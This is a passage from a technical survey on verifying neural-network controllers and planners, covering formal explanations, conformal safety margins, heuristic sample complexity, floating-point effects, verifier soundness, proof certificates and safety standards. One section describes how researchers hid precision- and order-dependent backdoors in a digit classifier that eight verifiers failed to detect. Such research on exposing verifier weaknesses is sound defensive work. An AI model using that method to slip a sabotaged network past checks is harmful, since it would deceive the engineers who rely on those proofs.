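| Left and right | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Front and left | 3 | Yes | No, front is enough |

The decision has two formal explanations. Both are minimal, meaning that neither would still be an explanation if any of its inputs were removed, but only "front" is a minimum explanation, one with the fewest inputs possible.

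Changing one input at a time, as many saliency methods do, can miss this structure. If any one sensor switches to 0, the score is still at least 2 and the robot still brakes. A map that recorded only changes in the decision would therefore show all three sensors as irrelevant, although the robot would not brake if all three were 0. *FAME* points out that formal methods likewise cannot discard several inputs together just because they could discard each one alone.

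The simplest algorithm starts with every input fixed and tries to free them one by one. If it tries the front sensor first, a verifier confirms that the robot still brakes, so that sensor stays free. Freeing the left sensor as well would allow a score of 1, so the left sensor stays fixed, and so does the right. The resulting explanation is "left and right". Trying the left sensor and then the right gives "front" instead, so the order affects the size of the explanation.

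### The cost of a formal explanation

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that this algorithm needs one NP-complete verifier query per input. Finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many queries. Many tools save time by proving a weaker statement, in which the free inputs can change only slightly. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, *FAME* found sets of about 122 of the 784 pixels in 5.6 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 57 seconds and found sets of about 160. The other pixels could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

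*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended formal explanations to whole runs. Its explanations list inputs at each step that together force the entire sequence of actions. In one eight-step run on a grid, 5 of the 64 inputs were enough: part of the robot's position at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

Their fastest method for minimum explanations uses contrastive examples, which are sets of inputs that can alter the decision when changed. In the braking example, these are "front and left" and "front and right". Every explanation must fix at least one input from each, and the smallest set that does so is "front". The method averaged 39 seconds on the grid task and 267 seconds for a wheeled robot with nine inputs per step. These networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for the grid and 32 for the robot,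 and the longest runs had 14 steps.

Bassan and colleagues also checked LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score the importance of each input. Between 2% and 23% of the methods' explanations were formally valid for single decisions, and none were valid for runs of six steps or more. The test was strict because both methods were limited to as many inputs as the minimum explanation contained, which left no room for an unnecessary input. But the result shows that a high importance score does not prove that an input determines the decision.

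### Using an explanation to look for failures

An explanation can also help testers decide where to search. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a policy as a graph that people can read. Each node is a group of similar states from recorded runs, with a label such as "near the start", and each arrow has a probability estimated from those runs. The model checker Storm then looks for likely paths to unsafe nodes.

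If Storm finds no violations, the method runs the policy from the states with the highest estimated risk. It also alters states to make them less like the recorded data, since failures in such states are more likely to have gone unnoticed. Limited to 100 runs per task, this search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a navigation task, more than either of two other search methods. Storm alone found 5 to 11 per task. In a third task, insulin dosing, the competing method DRLFuzz found more violations, but they were more similar to one another.

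These counts may not match the number of real failures. The algorithm records a violation when a learned estimate of risk exceeds a limit, whether or not a collision occurs, and an altered state may be one the system could never reach. Engineers should therefore replay each reported failure from a real starting state.

One experiment added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in the graph for either task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the navigation task. Relying on the graph alone would have led to both policies being declared safe. The graph is a simplified copy of the policy, and like a distilled tree, it can differ from the original in ways that affect safety. In the maze, it preserved the policy's action in only 51% of its nodes.

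Le and colleagues also state a theorem that bounds the probability of missing a violation. The theorem assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group already marked as risky, and that the learned risk estimate is accurate everywhere. Nobody can check these assumptions without already knowing where the failures are. The proof doesn't account for the limited number of test runs.

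### Explanations for engineers and investigators

The strongest case for explanations is that they save engineers time, because a readable path to a failure is easier to act on than a list of numbers. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) found that how three driving planners depend on parts of their camera images helps predict their collision risk. Computing this dependence is still too slow for use on the road, but it could help engineers choose which recorded scenes to examine.

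Accident investigators instead ask why the vehicle acted as it did. *D'BEAST* (2026) links a driving agent's choice to particular bad experiences in its training log. It replays the training without one of these events and compares the agent's preferences. Formal explanations can also help, but investigators have to read them carefully. In the braking example, "front" is enough to explain why the robot braked, but the robot would also have braked with the front sensor at 0. Investigators need the contrastive examples to find out what would have changed the outcome.

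A formal explanation of a decision does not show that the system is safe. Even a robot's decision to drive into a wall has a formal explanation, which may be correct. When the decision is right, the proof still usually covers very little. If a robot brakes at a front distance reading of 0.83 metres, a formal explanation might prove that it brakes at exactly 0.83 metres whatever the other sensors show, but the proof would not cover a reading of 0.82 metres. To get safety evidence, an engineer would have to replace the single value with a range, such as "at most 1 metre", and run the verifier again.

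## Guarantees that hold on average or with high probability

When a network is too large to verify and no conventional code can provide the guarantee, its developers can still run it many times and count the failures. If each run independently ends in a collision with probability p, the chance of N runs without a collision is (1 − p)^N. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 runs without a collision, the developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is at most 0.0003 per run. At any higher rate, 10,000 runs without a collision would occur less than 5% of the time.

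For N runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate rises from about 3/N with no collisions to 4.7/N with one and 6.3/N with two. Showing at this confidence level that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a collision, and the count must start again if the network is retrained. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs among the field's open problems.

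The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. The highway car's 1,000 simulations without a crash supported a limit of 0.3% for traffic in which other cars rarely or never braked. The limit must also be calculated from the number of whole runs. The airship's 30,000 steps without a crash are not 30,000 independent trials, because each step within a flight starts where the previous one ended.

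### A safety margin from 99 past errors

A robot among pedestrians depends on forecasts of where they will walk. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that turns a record of past forecasting errors into a safety margin. Suppose a network forecasts each pedestrian's position one second ahead, and the margin should be large enough in 95% of cases:

1. Collect 99 cases that played no part in training. In each, measure the distance between the forecast and the actual position.
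2. Sort the errors. With k errors and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is the error with rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here the rank is 100 · 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest error sets the margin. Suppose it is 0.6 metres.
3. Add the distance that the robot has to keep from people anyway. If that is 0.5 metres, the planner stays 1.1 metres away from the forecast position.

Adding the next error to the 99 old ones makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This argument works for any network, though a less accurate one gets a larger margin.

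Exchangeability is the condition that nothing sets the new case apart, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source satisfy this condition, but it fails if the recordings come from an office district and the robot then works outside a school. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that exchangeability between the old data and the new rarely holds in real deployments.

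The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases the developers might have collected. About one set in 40 contains so few large errors that the resulting margin covers less than 90% of future cases, and the developers cannot tell from their 99 errors whether they have such a set.

### From one forecast to a whole drive

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues built a planner that makes new forecasts at every step and stays at least the margin away from each forecast position. To cover a drive of T steps, they divide δ by T, so that the failure probabilities of the individual steps add up to at most δ.

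This takes much more data. With 20 steps and a 95% target, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.0025, and the formula sets the margin to the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 399 cases, and with exactly 399 it equals the largest error among them. Alternatively, the developers can record only the largest error along each pedestrian's path. Then 99 cases are enough, but the planner has to keep the same margin at every step, even the first, where forecasts are usually accurate.

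Lindemann and colleagues first tested their method on three simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration cases. The pedestrians stayed within the margins at all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%), compared with the guaranteed 95%. The method adds up the probabilities of error at each step, which is cautious because a forecast that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next.

In a second test, run in the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and came closer to them than its safety distance allowed in 1 of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but one failure in 100 runs gives an upper limit of 4.7% on the failure rate, just under the permitted 5%. The test also departed from the theorem in two ways. They divided δ by 30 instead of by the drive's 60 planning steps, because they had too little data, and they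 let the planner cut into the margin when it had no other option. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a plan with the full margin at every step, which may be impossible in a dense crowd.

### Pedestrians who react to the car

The theorem also assumes that the robot's movements do not affect anyone else's. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a slow, cautious car and calculate a small margin from the recordings. With that margin, the car drives closer to people, who step aside or hurry, and the forecasts become less accurate than in the recordings. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. New recordings give a larger margin, but using it changes how the car drives and therefore how pedestrians behave again.

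Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the plan in small steps. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, drive with it many times, and find the margin q that the recorded errors call for. The next margin is q plus an allowance for how much the pedestrians might react to the change of plan. If the reaction is at most κ metres for each metre by which the margin changes, and q is smaller than the current margin r, the next margin is

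(q + κ · r) / (1 + κ).

With r = 2 metres, q = 1 metre and κ = 0.25, the next margin is 1.2 metres. This is 0.8 metres smaller than before, so the pedestrians' paths may shift by up to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres, which is the amount the margin adds to q. If q stays at 1 metre, the margin after that is 1.04 metres.

They also choose a higher rank so that the margin holds with 95% confidence for the data actually collected, not just on average over possible data sets. With 1,000 runs and a 90% target, this means using the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

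In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, a margin calibrated without the car's influence was about 0.54 metres. The pedestrian's path stayed within it in almost no runs, against a target of 90%. The new method's margin settled at about 0.78 metres and met the target. A pedestrian who leaves the margin is not necessarily hit, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car. In a second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, every method, including those without a valid guarantee, avoided all collisions. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions.

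The weak point is κ, which depends on an unknown limit to how strongly people react to a car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow an estimate from data instead, but the guarantee is then only as good as the estimate. Each update also has a 5% chance of relying on unlucky data. Over 20 updates these chances add up to 100%, so the theorem does not guarantee that all 20 margins are valid.

Binny's *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process stabilizes. Another remedy is to widen the margin to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the recorded one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this kind of robust conformal prediction in a planner, and its margins met their targets in simulation under several kinds of shift. Engineers must still decide in advance how large a shift to allow for.

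### How many problems a learned heuristic needs

Statistical guarantees can also apply to plan cost. When A* uses a learned heuristic, developers can measure the average extra cost of its plans on their training problems. They also need to know how far the average on future problems could exceed the measured one.

Sakaue and Oki (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A* Search*, answer this for problems that share the same n nodes and the same goal, while the start, the edges and their costs may vary. The problems must be independent draws from one distribution. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the confidence level, their bound after N training problems is

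average extra cost in future ≤ average extra cost in training + H · √(n²/N).

H is the largest possible extra cost. If no edge costs more than ℓ, H is at most ℓ(n − 1), because a path without loops has at most n − 1 edges. For the last term to be no larger than ℓ, n · √(n²/N) must be at most about 1, so N must be at least about n⁴. For a graph with 1,000 nodes, roughly a 32 by 32 grid, this is 10^12 training problems, which would take about 32 years to solve at a thousand per second.

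The theorem shows that this number is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. The number has to cover every possible choice of heuristic values, including those no sensible training would produce. The n² in the formula comes from the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the heuristic is. Roughly, it is the largest number of problems for which some choice of heuristic values can produce any desired pattern of good and bad plans. A heuristic that flexible can do well on its training problems by accident. Sakaue and Oki proved that the pseudo-dimension for A* is between about n and about n². For the lower bound, they constructed n − 4 problems and showed that, for any subset of them, suitable heuristic values make A* return a three-edge path instead of a two-edge one in that subset.

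If edge costs are whole numbers of moderate size, the upper limit falls to about n, and 10^9 problems are enough. The same number is enough for other costs if the developers measure inconsistency along the optimal paths instead of the extra cost. Measuring inconsistency can make the training average much higher, though, so the final bound is not always better.

Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced the summed inconsistency with the largest overestimate on each optimal path, which is usually smaller. Their bound still needs about n³ problems, or about a billion for a graph with 1,000 nodes. But they also assume that only the start varies, so such a graph has only 999 different problems, and solving them all takes far less work than sampling a billion.

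Two of their other results depend less on the size of the graph. The first concerns pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances in a simplified puzzle, such as a Rubik's Cube with only its corners. A heuristic trained on a table with m entries has a pseudo-dimension of about m instead of n, and m is usually far smaller. The second is a bound for ReLU networks that depends mainly on the number of weights and layers. It also covers heuristics that take the goal as an input, for which no such bound existed before.

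### Training a network not to overestimate

Futuhi and Sturtevant's training method treats the heuristic as a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible number of moves. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct number. Suppose the true distance is 8 moves, and one network gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 7, while another gives 60% to 8 and 40% to 9. Cross-entropy is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for both, although only the second network risks an overestimate.

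The new loss, Cross-Entropy Admissibility, also gives credit for lower numbers. If h* is the true distance and pₖ the probability given to k moves, the loss for one state is

−ln(sum of (k/h*)^β · pₖ for k from 1 to h*) − η · ln(p at h*).

With β = 1, the first term is −ln(0.6 + 0.4 · 7/8) = 0.05 for the first network and 0.51 for the second. A larger β penalises low estimates more, which matters because a heuristic that always returned 0 would be admissible but useless. The second term, with a small weight η, moves the network's estimates towards the exact answer.

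They tested the loss by compressing four pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube into small networks. The table shows three of them. A higher average estimate guides the search better, provided that the heuristic does not overestimate. The last column is for a conventionally compressed pattern database, which never overestimates and is about the same size as the network.

| Pattern | Average in full table | New loss: average, overestimates per million | Cross-entropy: average, overestimates per million | Compressed table: average |
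|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 8.76, 0.3 | 8.76, 2,000 | 6.84 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.92, 90 | 7.46, 90,000 | 6.68 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 7.45, 20 | 8.44, 14,000 | 6.83 |

The rate of overestimates therefore varies widely around the paper's headline figure of about one per million states. The paper also describes the corner heuristic as fully admissible, but 0.3 overestimates per million amounts to about 26 of the 88 million states. For seven edges, the number of overestimated states is about 10,000.

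Engineers could remove these last errors by storing the correct value wherever the network's estimate is too high, much as Christensen and colleagues did with aircraft advisories. For the corners, storing 26 values would turn a statistical result into a worst-case one, provided the network computes exactly the same outputs during the search as it did when the errors were found.

### An average says nothing about the next problem

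Suppose a planner finds the lowest-cost plan for 999 of 1,000 problems, and its plan for the last one costs 1,000 more than the lowest-cost plan. The average extra cost is 1, but the extra cost on the next problem may be 1,000. Since extra cost is never negative, its average limits how often large values occur. If the average is at most 1, no more than one problem in ten can have an extra cost of 10 or more. The average does not show which problems those are. Guaranteeing a cost limit for every plan requires a worst-case bound, such as the one from capping the heuristic.

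A safety margin can meet its 95% target and still fail for every child if children make up 5% of pedestrians and the forecasts are wrong for all of them. Developers can calibrate separately for children, but only if they have enough data on children and the robot can recognise them.

### Proved limits on the probability of failure

Some methods prove an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of estimating it from runs. The predicate abstraction for actions with known failure probabilities does this for discrete problems. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) does it for the VerticalCAS networks, whose inputs are continuous.

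One method divides the network's inputs into cells and uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. A model of the aircraft assigns probabilities to the pilot's possible responses. The program then works backwards from the collision to bound the collision risk in each cell, always assuming the worst advisory and the worst next cell. Suppose the pilot follows an advisory with probability 0.8, which leads to cells with risks of up to 0.03, and does the opposite with probability 0.2, which leads to cells with risks of up to 0.2. The risk is then at most 0.8 · 0.03 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.064. If the network might also give another advisory in the same cell, with a risk of up to 0.09, the bound for the cell is 0.09.

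When the cells are large, the limit on the probability is too loose to be useful. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, the first division into cells gave a limit of 1. Splitting the cells in the critical regions lowered it to 0.0268, with 12 million cells. The analysis of the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that an encounter starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation has a probability of at most 0.0605 of ending in a near collision, for any starting altitudes and vertical speeds within the model's range.

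Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points. If none of the runs from a point failed, they would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure from that point is at most 0.003. The proved limit holds with certainty for every starting point, but only under the assumed probabilities, which have pilots accelerating the wrong way 20% of the time after any advisory other than "clear of conflict". If real pilots do so more often, the limit may be too low. An ordinary reachability proof would not need these probabilities, but it would probably fail here, because some unlikely sequence of accelerations can nearly always cause a collision.

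The policy itself can also be random, drawing each action from the probabilities its network outputs. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups similar states and computes the lowest and highest probability of each action within a group. It uses samples of the network's outputs to choose where to split a group, and mixed-integer programming to compute these bounds. Because the samples affect only the splits, an unlucky sample can make the result looser but not wrong.

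For a cruise control over seven steps, the proved limit on the risk of a crash ranged from 0.62, after 29 minutes of computation, to 0.031, after 152 minutes, depending on the shape and size of the groups. A high limit may therefore reflect a coarse analysis more than a dangerous policy. The paper's printed formula for the highest probability of an action is wrong because it uses 1 minus the lowest score of each other action instead of the lowest score itself. When two actions both score 0, the formula gives an upper limit of 27% for a probability that is 50%. The theorem holds only if the code uses the correct formula.

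Other tools rely on sampling for the result itself. Marzari and colleagues compare programs that map the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. For a vertical collision avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the sampling-based ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds and found about 90% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.02%. Developers can use such a map to choose where to retrain the network or where a shield should step in, but they cannot assume that inputs outside it are safe, because the map is incomplete.

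## Checking whether a claimed guarantee covers the deployed system

The proofs in the earlier sections apply to a model, which consists of a network that computes with exact numbers, equations for the robot's motion, and a written property. The deployed robot runs compiled code on a particular chip, among people whom the equations may not describe. A correct proof may therefore not cover the robot, and anyone who relies on it has to check each point where the model and the robot could differ.

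### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Adding from left to right therefore gives

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0, but 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 = 1.

With exact numbers, both sums are 1. The 64-bit format also gets both right, and only goes wrong in this way at 2^53.

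A neuron may add up hundreds of terms, and the order of the additions depends on the device. *TAO* (2025) attributes varying outputs in deployed networks to differences in this order, to libraries that merge several operations into one, and to changes in scheduling. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the ONNX file a verifier reads does not specify these details. Some researchers therefore write the network as a C program and verify that instead.

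Rounding matters most when two scores are nearly equal. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used this to find cases in which two verifiers gave false proofs. Szász and colleagues showed that an attacker can also use rounding to switch a whole network to wrong answers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on how the device calculates. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 98.11% on images in batches of ten and 0.11% on single images. A laboratory that tested this second network in batches would approve it, but it would give wrong answers on a robot that processes one camera frame at a time.

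Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on such networks. None reliably detected the backdoor that depends on precision, or the best hidden of the three that depend on the order of additions. This second backdoor never activated on the devices they tested, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because engineers rarely know every order a device might use. Running the verifiers in exact arithmetic would not help, because they would still analyse a network without rounding errors rather than the deployed one.

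If a device always adds in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and apply the same rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of one small step, so additions are exact in any order as long as the result stays within range.

A third option is for the verifier to widen its limits at every neuron by a bound on the rounding error. For n products added in any order, a standard bound is about n · u · S, where S is the sum of the products' absolute values and u is 2^−24 in 32-bit arithmetic. With 1,000 products and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006. In the attack's sum, n is 3 and S is about 2^25, so the margin is about 6 and both possible results fall inside it. The bound does not cover libraries that replace the sum with a different calculation, as some fast methods for image networks do.

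### Bugs in the verifier

If a verifier reports a hard property as proved and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the answer is right. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by testing verifiers on networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs and correct, stable answers nearly everywhere else. The usual quick searches do not find these planted counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three leading verifiers.

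Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench property in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. A tool could therefore avoid mistakes by never answering "proved". The 2026 version also contains properties that hold. CORA proved 14 of the 60, found no counterexamples and made no mistakes. NeuralSAT also proved 14, found 13 counterexamples and received eight penalties.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as 15 correct answers earn, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 93.75% of the time. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty. Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples together with wrong answers, so some of these penalties may not reflect false proofs. The count could also miss false proofs, because they go unpenalized if nobody finds a counterexample.

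Rounding complicates the scoring too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both results could be valid under the rules. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of one program. If that output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

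### Proofs that a small program can check

A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample, and proving a mature verifier correct would be "close to infeasible", according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Some verifiers therefore output their proof as a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

A certificate for the earlier proof that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5, for x between −1 and 1, lists the constraints that contradict one another in each branch. When the first neuron is active, these are y > 1.5, y = x and x ≤ 1, which together give the false statement 1 > 1.5. The other branch gives the same contradiction, with −x in place of x. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear constraints contradict one another, some weighted sum of them is a false statement like this one.

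According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker confirms that the certificate starts from the original query, then goes through the tree branch by branch. It checks that every intermediate conclusion follows a permitted rule and that every branch ends in a contradiction. If a step fails, the checker warns the user.

Certificates can be huge because a proof with a million branches needs a million contradictions. Short certificates for every true property would imply that NP = coNP, which is unproven and which most experts expect to be false. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary proof steps. The best method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

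The checker can have faults as well. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a rewrite in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proves properties of the new code. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), calculates with unlimited precision and lets users save time by accepting parts of a certificate unchecked.

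Certificates remove the need to trust the verifier, but they don't solve the rounding problem, because an exact checker confirms a property of the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. Most tools that give probabilistic guarantees don't produce certificates. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* explains that checking such certificates would require formal libraries for probability theory.

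### When the robot or its surroundings differ from the model

The earlier robot travelled at 2 metres per second, began to brake 2.4 metres from a wall, and stopped 0.4 metres short of it. The proof assumed braking at 1 metre per second squared. If a wet floor limits braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at 0.4 metres per second. It also needs 2.5 metres if it brakes at the assumed rate but starts a quarter of a second late.

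Engineers can look for such differences before deployment by replaying recorded drives through the model. If a recorded state lies outside the set that the model predicts from the state before it, the model is wrong in that situation. After deployment, a run-time monitor can make the same comparison continuously. The table gives examples of assumptions a monitor can check.

| Assumption | What the monitor compares | What it can miss |
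|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | Measured and commanded braking | Brakes that have worn since the robot last braked hard |
| Sensor readings are at most 0.1 seconds old | Time stamps and the current time | A faulty clock |
| The position is correct to within 5 cm | Two separate position estimates | An error that affects both |
| Nobody walks faster than 2 m/s | The speeds of tracked people | A person whom the sensors have not detected |
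| Forecasts stay within a 95% margin | The share of errors outside it | Failures concentrated in a small group |

The monitor in the last row needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If the margin covers 95% of cases and the cases are independent, the chance that 12 or more out of 100 fall outside it is about 0.4%. Seeing that many is therefore good evidence that conditions have changed, although people may have been at risk while the monitor was collecting that evidence.

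A monitor often detects a broken assumption only after it has begun to affect safety. On the wet floor, the monitor detects the weaker braking only when the robot is already braking as hard as it can. Testing the brakes at low speed at the start of each shift would reveal the problem sooner. The fallback also has to work without the failed assumption. Stopping is a poor response to failing brakes if the robot waits until it is close to a wall, but slowing down as soon as a test fails allows for the weaker brakes.

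### Retrained and compressed networks

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, and so does quantisation, which stores them with fewer digits to save memory and time.

The truck policy from the section on discrete planning shows how a small rounding change can lead to an unsafe action. Its score for "drive" is ReLU(y − 3.5) + ReLU(3.5 − y) + 1, where y is the number of packages, and its score for "unload" in the yard is 2. With three packages, "drive" scores 1.5, so the truck unloads. If quantisation rounds both constants from 3.5 to 4, "drive" scores 2 and the two actions tie. A program that breaks ties in favour of "drive" then sends three packages onto a bridge that can carry two.

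Engineers can sometimes reuse the old proof. If the verifier recorded the safe action's minimum lead in score, they only need to show that the scores have changed too little to erase it. In the truck's case, rounding erased the entire lead of 0.5, so the old proof no longer applies. If rounding had raised the score for "drive" by at most 0.4 and left the score for "unload" unchanged, "unload" would still lead by at least 0.1.

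A verifier can also reuse its earlier division of the problem into branches. The old branches still cover every case, so the verifier recalculates each branch's bounds with the new weights and splits further only where the bounds have become too loose. A third approach is to treat each weight as a range in the original proof, which then covers every network whose weights fall within those ranges. This makes the bounds looser, so it suits small changes such as rounding better than it suits retraining.

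### Proving the software around the network

A shield's guarantee depends on its code as well as its algorithm. Until recently, proving a realistically large program correct took experts years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and look for crashes, and turned each test into a theorem about every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the small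 core of the proof checker Rocq confirmed them.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody could read that much, so trust in them depends on the checker and on the statements it checked. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

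Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for the x86 processors common in ordinary computers. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) use AI agents to verify a small operating system against a model that includes interrupts and power failures.

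For planners, the main gap is in which properties the 123 proofs cover. A collision checker that always answers "free" would satisfy them because it never crashes. A useful theorem would establish that the checker answers "free" only if the robot's shape touches no obstacle anywhere along the path. Anthropic's proofs also assume a single-threaded program, so they don't cover a planner that spreads its search over several processor cores.

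The remaining bugs in verified software tend to be outside the proofs, as an experiment on a file-compression library verified in Lean shows. Claude attacked the library overnight with 16 fuzzers, without knowing that it was verified (kirancodes.me). Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code in 105 million runs (results quoted by jmason.ie, 2026), but Claude found two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was in Lean's supporting C++ code, which every proof had assumed to be correct.

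Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. Shields are well placed to benefit because their requirements can be as short as one line, such as "No two robots enter the same cell or swap cells."

### What aviation and road standards ask for

Established aviation standards call for developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This does not work for a neural network, which has no line of code for "turn when another aircraft approaches". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need to cover.

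SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing that standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft and called it a "process standard". Such a standard governs how developers work and what evidence they keep, so complying with it does not prove that a particular network avoids collisions. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE also lists a draft analysis, with a target date of June 2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned policies.

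The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI and safety in road vehicles, in 2024. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but handles a situation badly. Manufacturers following ISO/PAS 8800 argue that the system is safe, using evidence about its requirements, training data, tests and behaviour after release. The specification does not require a formal proof about the network.

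### Auditing "our warehouse robots are verified collision-free"

Suppose a company with 80 robots makes this claim and gives an auditor two results. The first is a theorem that its PIBT shield never sends two robots into the same cell or makes them swap cells. The second is a verifier's report that the policy network never chooses "forward" when the front distance reading is at most 1 metre. The auditor asks nine questions.

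1. What can the robots collide with? The theorem covers only collisions between robots. People, shelves and forklifts come under the second result.

2. Do the robots fit the model? They are 0.9 metres long and 0.7 metres wide, and the cells are 1 metre wide. A robot that turns on the spot needs a circle 1.14 metres across, so its corners reach 7 centimetres into the neighbouring cells. Two robots can touch while obeying the theorem.

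3. Does every command pass through the shield? Staff can steer a robot by remote control, and a recovery routine reverses robots that get stuck. Both bypass the shield.

4. What happens if a robot is late? The theorem assumes that all robots move at once. The company's logs show delays of up to 0.8 seconds, and the shield does not wait for a robot to confirm that it has left a cell. The robot behind may run into it.

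5. Would the second result prevent a collision even if it held? The robots travel at 2 metres per second and need 2 metres to stop. A rule that applies only within 1 metre comes too late.

6. Did the verifier finish? The company divided the input region into 400 parts. The verifier proved 388 and ran out of time on 12, so the property is unproved.

7. Would the query catch a bad network? The auditor runs it on a network that always drives forward. If the verifier reports "proved", the company has probably written the property the wrong way round, as Marzari and colleagues did in their robot example.

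8. Is this the network on the robots? The company verified a 32-bit file in March. It retrained the network in June and now runs an 8-bit version, so even a complete proof from March would not apply.

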